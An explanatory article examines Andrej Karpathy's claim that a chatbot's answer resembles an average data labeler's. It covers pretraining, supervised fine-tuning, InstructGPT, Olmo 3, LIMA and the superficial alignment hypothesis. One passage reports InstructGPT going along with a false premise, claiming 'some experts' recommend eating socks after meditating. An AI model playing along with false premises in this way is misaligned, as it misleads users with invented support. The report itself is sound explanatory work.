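# Why a language model's answers reflect its human data labelers

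## The claim that asking an AI is asking a data labeler

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Companies first train the model on an enormous amount of internet text, then on examples of good answers, many of which come from people they pay to write or judge them. The industry calls these people data labelers, or sometimes annotators or contractors. Users rarely hear of them and may easily suppose that a chatbot's answer comes from an independent machine intelligence that has looked into the matter.

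After someone suggested asking an AI how to run the government, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued on X on 29 November 2024 that people have too inflated an idea of what it means to "ask an AI" anything. They should think of it more as "asking the average data labeler" on the internet, he wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* includes his follow-up, in which he wrote that for advice on running a government, one might as well ask "Mary from Ohio", pay her $10, and give her 30 minutes to do some research. Mary must also follow the company's 100-page document on how to answer such questions, so her own opinions about government have little effect on her answer.

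Karpathy had first-hand experience of this work. He was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and in May 2026 he joined its rival Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In between, according to his own biography, he led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, a job that included in-house data labeling, and then returned to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 to improve the GPT-4 model for ChatGPT. His post draws on that experience and offers no data.

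In Karpathy's example, a user asks for the top ten sights in Amsterdam. He said a labeler had probably seen a similar question, researched it for 20 minutes with Google and TripAdvisor, and written down ten places. The company then trained the model to give that list as the correct answer. If the labelers never covered a city, the model fills in similar kinds of places from what it learned from the internet. Tencent News' *Andrej Karpathy引争议*, a Chinese article on the dispute, reprints the replies in English. One reader objected that labelers don't write all these lists and mostly grade answers against a set of rules. Karpathy granted that the world has too many places to cover, but said that labelers write some of the lists by hand and that the model applies their form to new cities. He added a comparison that someone could check, saying that the instant answer is roughly what a user would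 receive an hour after sending the same question to the company's labeling team.

### From internet text to an assistant

The argument depends on how companies train these models, which Karpathy explained in his February 2025 video *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*.

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and "hello world" is two of them. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model is trained to predict the next token. Companies collect web pages and filter out spam, malware sites and the like. The result is similar to FineWeb, a public dataset from Hugging Face of about 44 terabytes and 15 trillion tokens. The network is a long mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a sequence of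 tokens and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable.

In Karpathy's example, the stretch of text ends in "Viewing Single" and the next token is "Post". An untrained network might give "Post" a probability of 3 percent. After one adjustment, it might give "Post" 4 percent, while another token, such as "Direction", drops from 4 percent to 2. Over trillions of tokens, the network's probabilities come to match the patterns of the text. To write with the finished network, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

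Pretraining yields a base model, which continues documents. Karpathy typed "What is 2+2" into the base version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first continuation more or less answered the question and then moved on to philosophy. Further attempts produced different text because each one is a new series of random draws. When he typed the start of a list of the top ten landmarks in Paris, the model continued it with landmarks. When he pasted in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on zebras, it reproduced a long stretch of the article word for word. The base model had clearly retained a lot from the web, but its output depended on what kind of document the prompt looked like.

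A language model may treat a request as part of the wrong kind of document. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the company's earlier model GPT-3 that was further trained with the help of labelers. OpenAI asked both models to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to Earth. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page. A page with one such line may well be a list of exercises.

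Yet a base model will also produce assistant-like answers if the prompt is written as a dialogue. Karpathy had ChatGPT write an introduction to a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable, helpful AI assistant, with a few sample turns, and then added his own question about why the sky is blue. The Llama base model explained Rayleigh scattering, the scattering of sunlight by air, and then wrote the human's next question too. When he gave it the question without the dialogue, it produced only more questions.

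So part of the assistant exists before any labeler has written anything for that model, which limits how much one can credit to the labelers. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. In two finished assistants, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found a direction in the networks' internal activity that corresponds to the assistant character. They then pushed the matching base models along that direction and had them complete sentences in which a speaker describes itself. The completions shifted toward helpful kinds of people. The researchers concluded that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful and harmless human characters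 already in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

All such demonstrations are harder to interpret with recent models, because their pretraining text may include transcripts of AI assistants. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that the Pile, an older collection of pretraining text, dates from before such transcripts existed in meaningful quantities, whereas the text used to train the newer model OLMo 2 contains them. Llama 3.1's pretraining text runs to the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, so its answer about the sky may partly reflect chatbot conversations that people had pasted onto the web, and through those the labelers of an earlier model. GPT-3 is a clearer example of a model that learned only from human writing.

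Post-training is everything a company does after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. In its simplest form, the company gives labelers a prompt or an unfinished conversation and asks them to write the ideal reply, called a demonstration. The labelers follow labeling instructions, the company's written rules for what makes a good answer, which Karpathy says usually run to hundreds of pages. The company then continues next-token training on these conversations instead of internet documents, using special tokens to mark whose turn it is. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Most companies follow it with preference training (RLHF), in which labelers compare answers instead of writing them.

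Post-training of this kind takes far less computation than pretraining. Karpathy's rough figures are three months on thousands of computers for pretraining and three hours for fine-tuning, and OpenAI said that training InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computation and data used in pretraining. OpenAI thought that so small an addition mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had found hard to bring out by prompting. If that is right, the labelers' examples determine how the model answers, but most of the knowledge and ability it draws on was there before they contributed. This is a reason for caution about the average-labeler picture, the view that a chatbot's answer is a statistical imitation of what its labelers would typically write.

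### The longer version of the claim

Karpathy's position was more careful by the time of the video. He still described ChatGPT's answers as a simulation of a labeler who has studied OpenAI's instructions, and told viewers they were not "magical AI". When a user asks for five landmarks in Paris, the model does not research the city's landmarks and rank them. If the training conversations include that exact question, the user will probably see something close to what one labeler wrote after 20 minutes on the internet.

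Karpathy attached several qualifications to this claim, some of which matter more than he acknowledged. One is that the labeler is often an expert. Companies hire people who can program to answer questions about code, so the "average" labeler for those questions may be highly skilled. In the replies to his original post, he had already mentioned physicians and the mathematician Terence Tao, who contributed some training data. He added that Tao's contributions do not make a model answer at his level, since the model may lack the underlying knowledge and reasoning.

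Most questions match nothing in the training conversations. In that case, Karpathy said, the answer is "a little bit more emergent": the model has learned from the labelers' lists that people want prominent, much-discussed landmarks, and it finds such landmarks in what it retained from pretraining. This is a large concession, because no labeler wrote the answer or looked anything up for it. The labelers contributed only a pattern for choosing landmarks and a style of writing. Karpathy maintained in 2024 that the labeler still "programs the answer" through the statistics of the examples. That is a fair description of how the answer's form is determined, but it is less clear that it applies to the facts.

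The third qualification is that labelers now seldom write replies from scratch, according to the video. More often, a language model drafts a reply and a person edits it. Karpathy showed UltraChat, a collection of conversations that he believed to be largely synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them, perhaps with some human editing. He argued that such collections still "have a seed in humans following labeling instructions". But this is a much smaller contribution than writing the replies, and further evidence is needed to establish how much labelers influence a model-written example.

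Finally, he exempted what he called thinking models, which companies also train by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. He said these models' answers to mathematical problems were no longer just imitations of a labeler. He left open whether the habits they learn from this training carry over to tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing.

### Source, method and standing

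Karpathy's sentence about the average data labeler makes three claims at once, and each can be true without the others.

The claim about source is that a chatbot's answers trace back to people who were following a company's rules. OpenAI said this of InstructGPT in 2022. Its procedure fitted the model to the preferences of the labelers, who produced the data, and of its own researchers, who guided the labelers through written instructions, comments on particular examples and informal conversation. OpenAI's customers also had some influence. In terms close to those Karpathy later used, OpenAI warned that fitting a model to "the average labeler preference" may be undesirable, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group whose preferences ought to count for more. Testing the claim for later models would mean looking for the labelers' views, wording and rules in the answers, and finding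 out how much came instead from web text or other models.

The claim about method is that the model statistically imitates its labelers, producing the tokens they would probably have written. This could be false even if the claim about source is true. A labeler may pick the best of five poems without being able to write any of them, and a model trained on such choices depends on labelers' taste but no longer copies their writing. When a model is trained on tasks whose answers can be checked, it doesn't depend on their taste either. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes this training as the major new stage of that year and says it took up computing power that the laboratories had originally intended for pretraining. Karpathy kept the imitation view for matters of opinion. In another post of December 2025, he advised against asking a model what "you" think about a topic, because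 the model will answer by adopting a personality implied by the statistics of its fine-tuning data.

The claim about standing, which prompted the post, is that a chatbot's answer deserves the trust you would give to such a person's brief research. Karpathy did not mean this as a dismissal, and he agreed warmly when a reader remarked that instant access to skilled labelers in many fields is profound and useful. But the standard he proposed is loose. The labeler's time grows from 20 minutes for Amsterdam to 30 for Mary, an hour for the labeling team and two hours at the end of the video, and the labeler is sometimes Mary and sometimes a physician. A physician's two hours deserve far more trust than Mary's 30 minutes, at least on a medical question.

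Even if the claims about source and method were both entirely correct, it would not follow that a model's answer has the same standing as a labeler's. The labeler who wrote about Amsterdam had looked the city up. A model that imitates the resulting list without a search tool reproduces the style of a researched answer without repeating the research, which is a reason to trust it less than the labeler. It was also trained on far more text than any labeler could read in a lifetime, which on many questions is a reason to trust it more. In November 2024, Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that Karpathy's view was correct "right now", but expected people to begin relying on AI within one or two years for very hard decisions, such as diagnosing a disease from limited information. He reasoned that training could make each step in a long chain of reasoning dependable and teach a model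 to recover when a step went wrong.

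## How fine-tuning on written answers makes a model imitate their writers

Supervised fine-tuning is the stage where a model most clearly learns to copy what people wrote. If the idea that a model answers like its average labeler holds at any stage, it should hold at this one, and the details of the procedure show how far it does.

### From a labeler's answer to a training example

The company first needs prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the research paper on InstructGPT, describes two sources. Customers typed some prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. Labelers made up the others, because people rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3 and OpenAI needed some to start with. OpenAI asked the labelers for any task they could think of, for instructions with several worked examples,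 and for tasks that matched the uses people had named when applying for access. A labeler then read each prompt, tried to work out what its author wanted, and wrote the answer. Labelers could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

Next, software turns the conversation into one long sequence of tokens. Special tokens that never occurred in pretraining mark each speaker's turn. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a short exchange about two plus two comes to 49 tokens in this format. When a user writes to the finished chatbot, the company's server puts the message into the same format, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model continue. The model is still continuing a document, but in every document it has seen in this format, an assistant's answer comes next.

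Training then raises the probability of each token in the labeler's answer, just as it did for web text in pretraining. The model predicts each token from the labeler's preceding words, even where it would have chosen different ones. Engineers call this teacher forcing. As a result, this stage doesn't train the model to continue from its own mistakes.

The number that training tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss. *Aegis* (2025), a paper on tracing errors in systems of several AI agents, gives it in the usual form. For one conversation it is

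$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, *y<sub><t</sub>* stands for the tokens before it, and *p* is the model's probability. The switch *m<sub>t</sub>* equals 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss is therefore low if the model found the labeler's answer likely all the way through, and a single token that it considered nearly impossible can raise it a lot.

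The prompt is text too, so a company could also train on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons against doing so: it wastes training signal on predicting users' questions, which an assistant doesn't need to do, and it can lead the model to memorize prompts instead of learning to respond to them. Developers have trained only on answers for several years. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) trains on every assistant reply in a longer conversation and uses the user's messages only as context. The developers of the Polish model Bielik also exclude the control tokens, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025). Some developers do train on both prompts and answers, as with the model in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which fills in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. But the usual choice matters for Karpathy's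 claim because it means the model learns to imitate whoever wrote the assistant's replies, not the users.

### Why the loss favors the labelers' own mix of answers

Suppose a company asks 100 labelers to name the top sight in Paris. Sixty write the Eiffel Tower, 25 the Louvre and 15 Notre-Dame. For simplicity, treat each name as a single token. The prompt is the same every time, so the model has to use one set of probabilities for all 100 answers.

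If the model predicts the labelers' own proportions of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, its average loss is about 0.94 nats per answer. If it instead predicts 0.98 for the Eiffel Tower and 0.01 for each of the others, its loss is almost zero on the 60 answers that name the tower but 4.61 nats on each of the other 40, and the average rises to about 1.85. Spreading the probability evenly, with a third for each sight, gives a smaller increase, to 1.10. Even a mild exaggeration of the majority view, such as 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, raises the average slightly, to 0.96.

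Each answer that names the Eiffel Tower pushes the model's score for the tower up, in proportion to how far the tower's probability falls short of 1. Each answer that names something else pushes the score down, in proportion to the tower's probability. If 60 of 100 answers name the tower and its probability is 0.60, the 60 upward pushes of 0.40 and the 40 downward pushes of 0.60 both total 24 and cancel out. If its probability is 0.98, the upward pushes total only 1.2 and the downward ones 39.2, so training brings the probability back down toward 0.60.

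The same holds for any set of answers. Write *p<sub>i</sub>* for the share of labelers who give answer *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* for the model's probability. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;=\; -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \;+\; \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the labelers' answers, 0.94 nats in this example. It comes entirely from their disagreement, and no model's expected loss can be lower. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labelers' shares. It is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise. For the overconfident prediction it is about 0.92 nats. The argument also applies to answers of many tokens, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

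So a model with the lowest possible loss would answer like a randomly chosen labeler. About 15 in 100 users would be told that Notre-Dame is the top sight, unless the company lowered the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors its most probable tokens. The formula does not depend on which sight is actually best.

Real training data rarely look like this example. InstructGPT's dataset has exactly as many demonstrations as prompts, so the model typically saw one person's answer to each question. With a single answer per prompt, a model minimizes its training loss by giving that answer a probability of 1, which amounts to memorizing it. It can learn how the labelers' answers vary only by treating similar prompts alike, for instance by combining what one person wrote about Paris with what others wrote about Rome and Vienna. How closely it matches the real variation depends on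 how much it combines answers in this way and how long the company trains it.

### InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations

InstructGPT became the template for later assistants. Its demonstration data contained 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 from labelers and 1,430 from customers. There were fewer distinct tasks than prompts, because OpenAI could make several training examples from one labeler's instruction. If the instruction was to classify the sentiment of a tweet, and the labeler supplied several tweets with answers, each example left a different tweet for the model to complete. The median answer was 18 tokens long for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. The demonstrations total roughly 600,000 tokens, about as much text as a handful of novels.

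Software classified over 96 percent of the roughly 110,000 prompts from all stages of training as English, but Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the true share was 99 percent or more because the software made mistakes. Fine-tuning the largest model on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day. That was about 0.13 percent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI said that training InstructGPT as a whole took "less than 2 percent" of the computation used for pretraining, and most of that went to preference training.

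OpenAI trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, the model's loss began to rise on demonstrations it had not trained on, the standard sign of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. But people rated its answers more highly after further passes, so OpenAI kept training and chose the final version by its score from a reward model.

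This result fits poorly with the average-labeler picture. Loss on unseen demonstrations measures how well the model predicts what a labeler would write for a new prompt, which is what a chatbot does according to that picture. By that measure, the model imitated labelers best after about one pass, but people preferred the answers it gave after more passes, when it imitated labelers less well. Perhaps the extra passes concentrated probability on the most typical answers, as in the 0.98 prediction for the Eiffel Tower. That would raise the loss but give users a typical answer more reliably, though this is only a guess. For the models that went on to preference training, OpenAI used only two passes and mixed in some pretraining text.

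A comparison in the same paper suggests that the labelers' answers had a large effect for their number. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from customers, both resulting models did slightly worse than the one fine-tuned on some 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers explain that public collections favor tasks that a program can easily grade, such as classification and answering questions. These made up about 18 percent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

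### Reciting an answer and generalizing from it

Karpathy expected a model asked a question from its fine-tuning data to give an answer close to the labeler's, though probably not word for word. Evidence from a later model broadly supports this. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, whose developers have published its 939,000 fine-tuning examples. They found that the model often reproduces particular examples closely in meaning but seldom character for character. In one case it produced an arithmetic problem from its training data with the same correct answer, 5184, and almost the same working, but different wrong options in the multiple choice. A program that compares characters rated the two texts only 70 percent similar. The researchers conservatively estimate that such programs would miss at least nine tenths of the reproduced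 material.

OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce an example that occurred in several versions or resembled text from earlier stages of training. A list of sights in Paris probably meets both conditions, unlike advice on an unusual family quarrel, which probably meets neither. If so, the model is most likely to recite a labeler's answer when that answer is much like other text on the internet, and in those cases it is hard to tell whose answer the user is getting. Barbero and colleagues compared whole examples, with question and answer together, so their results don't establish how often a user who asks a question from the data gets the original answer.

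The model has to generalize to all other questions. InstructGPT's best-known successes at this were in French and in programming, both of which were rare in its fine-tuning data. In one test, the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, whereas GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts in French. In another, they showed both models a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly.

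These examples are weaker evidence than they may seem. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate the point and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded. It often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, and GPT-3 also answered the programming question about half the time. The examples also come from the version after preference training, so the results can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone. Still, copying does not explain the French story. GPT-3 could already write French if someone prompted it carefully enough, and fine-tuning seems to have added the habit of following the instructions in the prompt. Calling the story what the average labeler would have written would be odd, since a labeler who knew no French couldn't have written it.

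The habit did not carry over to questions with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that "some experts" believe it helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few such questions for the model to learn how to handle them. But French was also rare in the data, and the model could follow instructions in French, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The difference may be that nearly all the other examples teach the model to go along with the request, which is right for an instruction in French but wrong for a question about eating socks.

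### Two million examples, mostly by other models

OpenAI never released InstructGPT's demonstrations, and companies seldom publish their current ones. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI does publish its data, and *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a complete modern example. The 7-billion-parameter size has two fine-tuning sets, one for the Think model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and one for the Instruct model, which answers directly. Each set has about 170 times as many examples as InstructGPT's, or slightly more.

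| Kind of example | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 448,769 | 446,371 |
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 373,762 |
| Programming | 669,354 | 328,614 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 110,295 |
| Multilingual | 98,597 | 99,987 |
| Other, including tool use and logic puzzles | 5,271 | 793,083 |
| Total | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |

The researchers trained both models for two passes over the data. The Think run covered 45.4 billion tokens, compared with 3.4 billion for Instruct, because its training examples contained long reasoning.

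Language models wrote nearly all of the answers in the Think set. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote most of them, and DeepSeek's R1 answered the chat, safety and multilingual prompts. The Olmo team used model answers even where human ones were available. For example, it kept 6,800 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of prompts and replies written by internet volunteers, but had R1 write new answers. The Instruct set may contain more human writing. The team reports replacing answers from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, but some of the set's older collections may still include text by people.

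The Think set is also closer to the Paris example than InstructGPT's data was, because many of its mathematics and programming prompts appear up to 16 times with different answers. The model sees a range of answers to one question, but they all come from a single writer, QwQ-32B. For many of the programming problems, the team also tested the answers and discarded those that failed, so the model learned from QwQ-32B's better attempts rather than its typical ones.

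A model can pick up more than the task from its teachers. The Olmo team also filtered out answers that mentioned other AI developers, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, and added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. The team reports that teaching a model to identify itself correctly takes considerable effort when so much of its training text comes from other models.

Olmo 3 is not unusual in relying on model-written answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a general move from human-curated instruction data toward synthetic data. It cites experiments in which models trained on a somewhat noisy synthetic set did about as well as models trained on a high-quality human one. Whether the writers are people or models, the loss is lowest when the model being trained reproduces their mix of answers, so Karpathy's claim about method changes little.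 The claim about source becomes much harder to establish, because any labeler's influence on Olmo 3 Think had to pass through QwQ-32B or R1 and then through the Olmo team's filters.

There also seems to be a limit to what a model can gain from imitating more answers. The Olmo team took a development version of the 7B Think model, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks, and fine-tuned it further on answers by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model that averaged 83.2. Olmo's scores fell on all ten benchmarks, and its average dropped to 64.5. The team conjectured that these answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from, and concluded that the model had little more to gain from imitation.

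## What comes from pretraining and what from the labelers' answers

OpenAI suggested that post-training mostly unlocks what a base model already has. If so, InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations could steer a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens because the model needed to learn very little from them. The labelers would mostly have shaped how the model used what it had learned in pretraining.

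### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Alignment here means turning a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a base model can continue many kinds of document, from recipes to court records, and alignment picks out one kind. The hypothesis implies that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment, which the researchers could test.

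"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. Four hundred of the examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more themselves in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks. In effect, the labelers for three quarters of the examples were people who had posted on the web for their own reasons, and whose posts happened to look like an assistant's answers. The base model had probably seen a lot of similar writing in pretraining, perhaps including some of the same pages.

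Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation although none of its 1,000 examples contained one, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at this.

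These results are impressive for 1,000 examples, but the percentages overstate LIMA's performance because they count ties in its favor. People preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57 percent of comparisons. The comparisons also measured only preference, and people can prefer a well-organized answer in a pleasant tone even if its content is no better.

Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's loss on unseen answers didn't track the quality of what it wrote, so they chose the final version by reading its output. As with InstructGPT's extra training passes, the version that best predicted people's answers was not the one that gave the best answers.

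### Comparing the models token by token

The success of a small dataset is indirect evidence, since it doesn't show what changed in the model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured the change directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a question and recorded its answer, always taking the most probable token. For each token in the answer, they then gave the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, and checked how highly it ranked that token.

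Across 1,000 questions, the assistant's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. Most of the remaining tokens belonged to phrases such as "Thank you", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", which set a tone, organize an answer or introduce a refusal. In one answer about a dog breed, the key word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its size were the base model's own top choices. The models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Two assistants with supervised fine-tuning only, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, gave similar results.

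Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning might be unnecessary. They wrote a prompt with general instructions and three sample answers in an assistant's style, and put it in front of each user's question. On the researchers' own set of test instructions, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or outscored their fine-tuned counterparts, which had been trained on thousands of answers.

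But these percentages don't show that the base model would have written the same answers on its own, because at every position it was continuing the assistant's words. In a 200-token answer, a match rate of 77.7 percent leaves about 45 positions where the base model would have preferred another token, and any of these could have led to a different answer. The match rate also gives every token the same weight, although a single token, such as "Sure" or "Sorry" at the start of an answer, can determine whether the user gets any help.

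Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) showed in *NUDGING* that a few such tokens can change a base model's answer. They let a large base model write and had a small assistant supply the next word whenever the base model's top choice had a probability below a set threshold. In one test problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 of them get called back, and the model has to work out how many didn't make the cut. The base version of Llama 2 70B answered 21 on its own. When the small assistant inserted openings such as "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", the base model worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

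Averaged over eleven benchmarks, the large Llama 2 base model scored 33.8 and the small 7-billion-parameter assistant scored 42.5. Together they scored 57.9, slightly more than the 56.7 of the large model's own fine-tuned version, although the assistant supplied only around a tenth of the tokens across the experiments. This is good evidence that most of the ability was already in the base model. It is also a reason to doubt that style is superficial, since the words "So, let's" turned a wrong answer into a right one without adding any information about basketball.

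Measurements inside the network also don't settle how deep the change goes. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral layer by layer. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the two versions' internal activity was almost identical until about layer 56 (a similarity score above 0.98) and differed mainly in the last few layers, next to the output. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly changed the model's wording. Yet the layers that ordinarily change most are apparently not the ones where a change helps most. When the researchers fine-tuned only the middle layers of a model for grade-school mathematics, it scored 37.5 percent, compared with 28 percent when they spread the same kind of training across all layers.

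### Whether more examples add ability

LIMA's evidence came from open-ended chat, where no answer is simply correct. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks that a program can grade. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Formatting mistakes nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the researchers added thousands more. Accuracy rose in proportion to a power of the number of examples.

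They also trained one copy of the base model Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of grade-school mathematics. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the LIMA version got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics version 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the LIMA version's answers better 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version's better only 0.24 percent of the time. This result weakens LIMA's original argument more than the accuracy figures do, because Zhou and colleagues had relied on preferences as evidence, and here the preferred model was usually wrong.

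It is less clear that the extra examples taught the model to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the model may only have learned to apply its reasoning more effectively. Their statistical evidence also doesn't separate style from reasoning very well. For the 8-billion-parameter model in mathematics, the total number of mistakes tracked formatting errors (*r*² = 0.93) almost as closely as reasoning errors (*r*² = 0.98).

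Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on Olmo 3, accepts much of the hypothesis but objects to the word "superficial" in its name. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* and his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), he argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behavior already latent in the base model, but that doing this well takes far more than 1,000 examples and the results are far from superficial. His team raised the average benchmark score of its OLMoE assistant from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. He adds that Meta would never have trained its own chat models on LIMA's examples alone.

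The best argument for Lambert's view comes from reinforcement learning. Developers once tried to teach models mathematics with millions of written solutions. They now get better results by letting a model attempt a few thousand problems and rewarding the successful attempts. A few thousand problems can hardly cover all of school mathematics, so the model must have already learned most of it. Lambert concedes that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, because it is hard to rule out that the model was exposed to it in pretraining.

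### The length of the shortest program

Part of this dispute is about words. Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "superficial", so their critics could test a stronger claim than their supporters meant to defend. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a quantity. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if it may use the model:

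$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here *T* is the task, *δ* the score to reach, *θ* the model's parameters and *P<sub>θ</sub>* a program with access to them. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program, a short one is enough given a pretrained model.

To adapt the model, the program can contain a prompt with sample answers, training examples on which it fine-tunes the model before using it, or a small set of extra parameters. The researchers count the bits in the script and in whatever it contains, but not in the model or in standard software libraries. They also use the model to compress the examples. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes up about log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is its fine-tuning loss in another unit. An answer that the base model would nearly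 have written anyway therefore adds almost no bits, and most of the bits used for the examples go to tokens to which the model gives low probability.

The programs were very short compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. One of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2 percent, while none of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6 percent without adaptation. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

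The same measure separates the contributions of pretraining and post-training. When Olmo 3 7B's parameters were set randomly, no program that the researchers tried got it above 1.1 percent on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best program got it to 67.6 percent, so pretraining makes the performance possible. But reaching that performance can still take a lot of information. The pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the score, because post-training had already done what the long program did.

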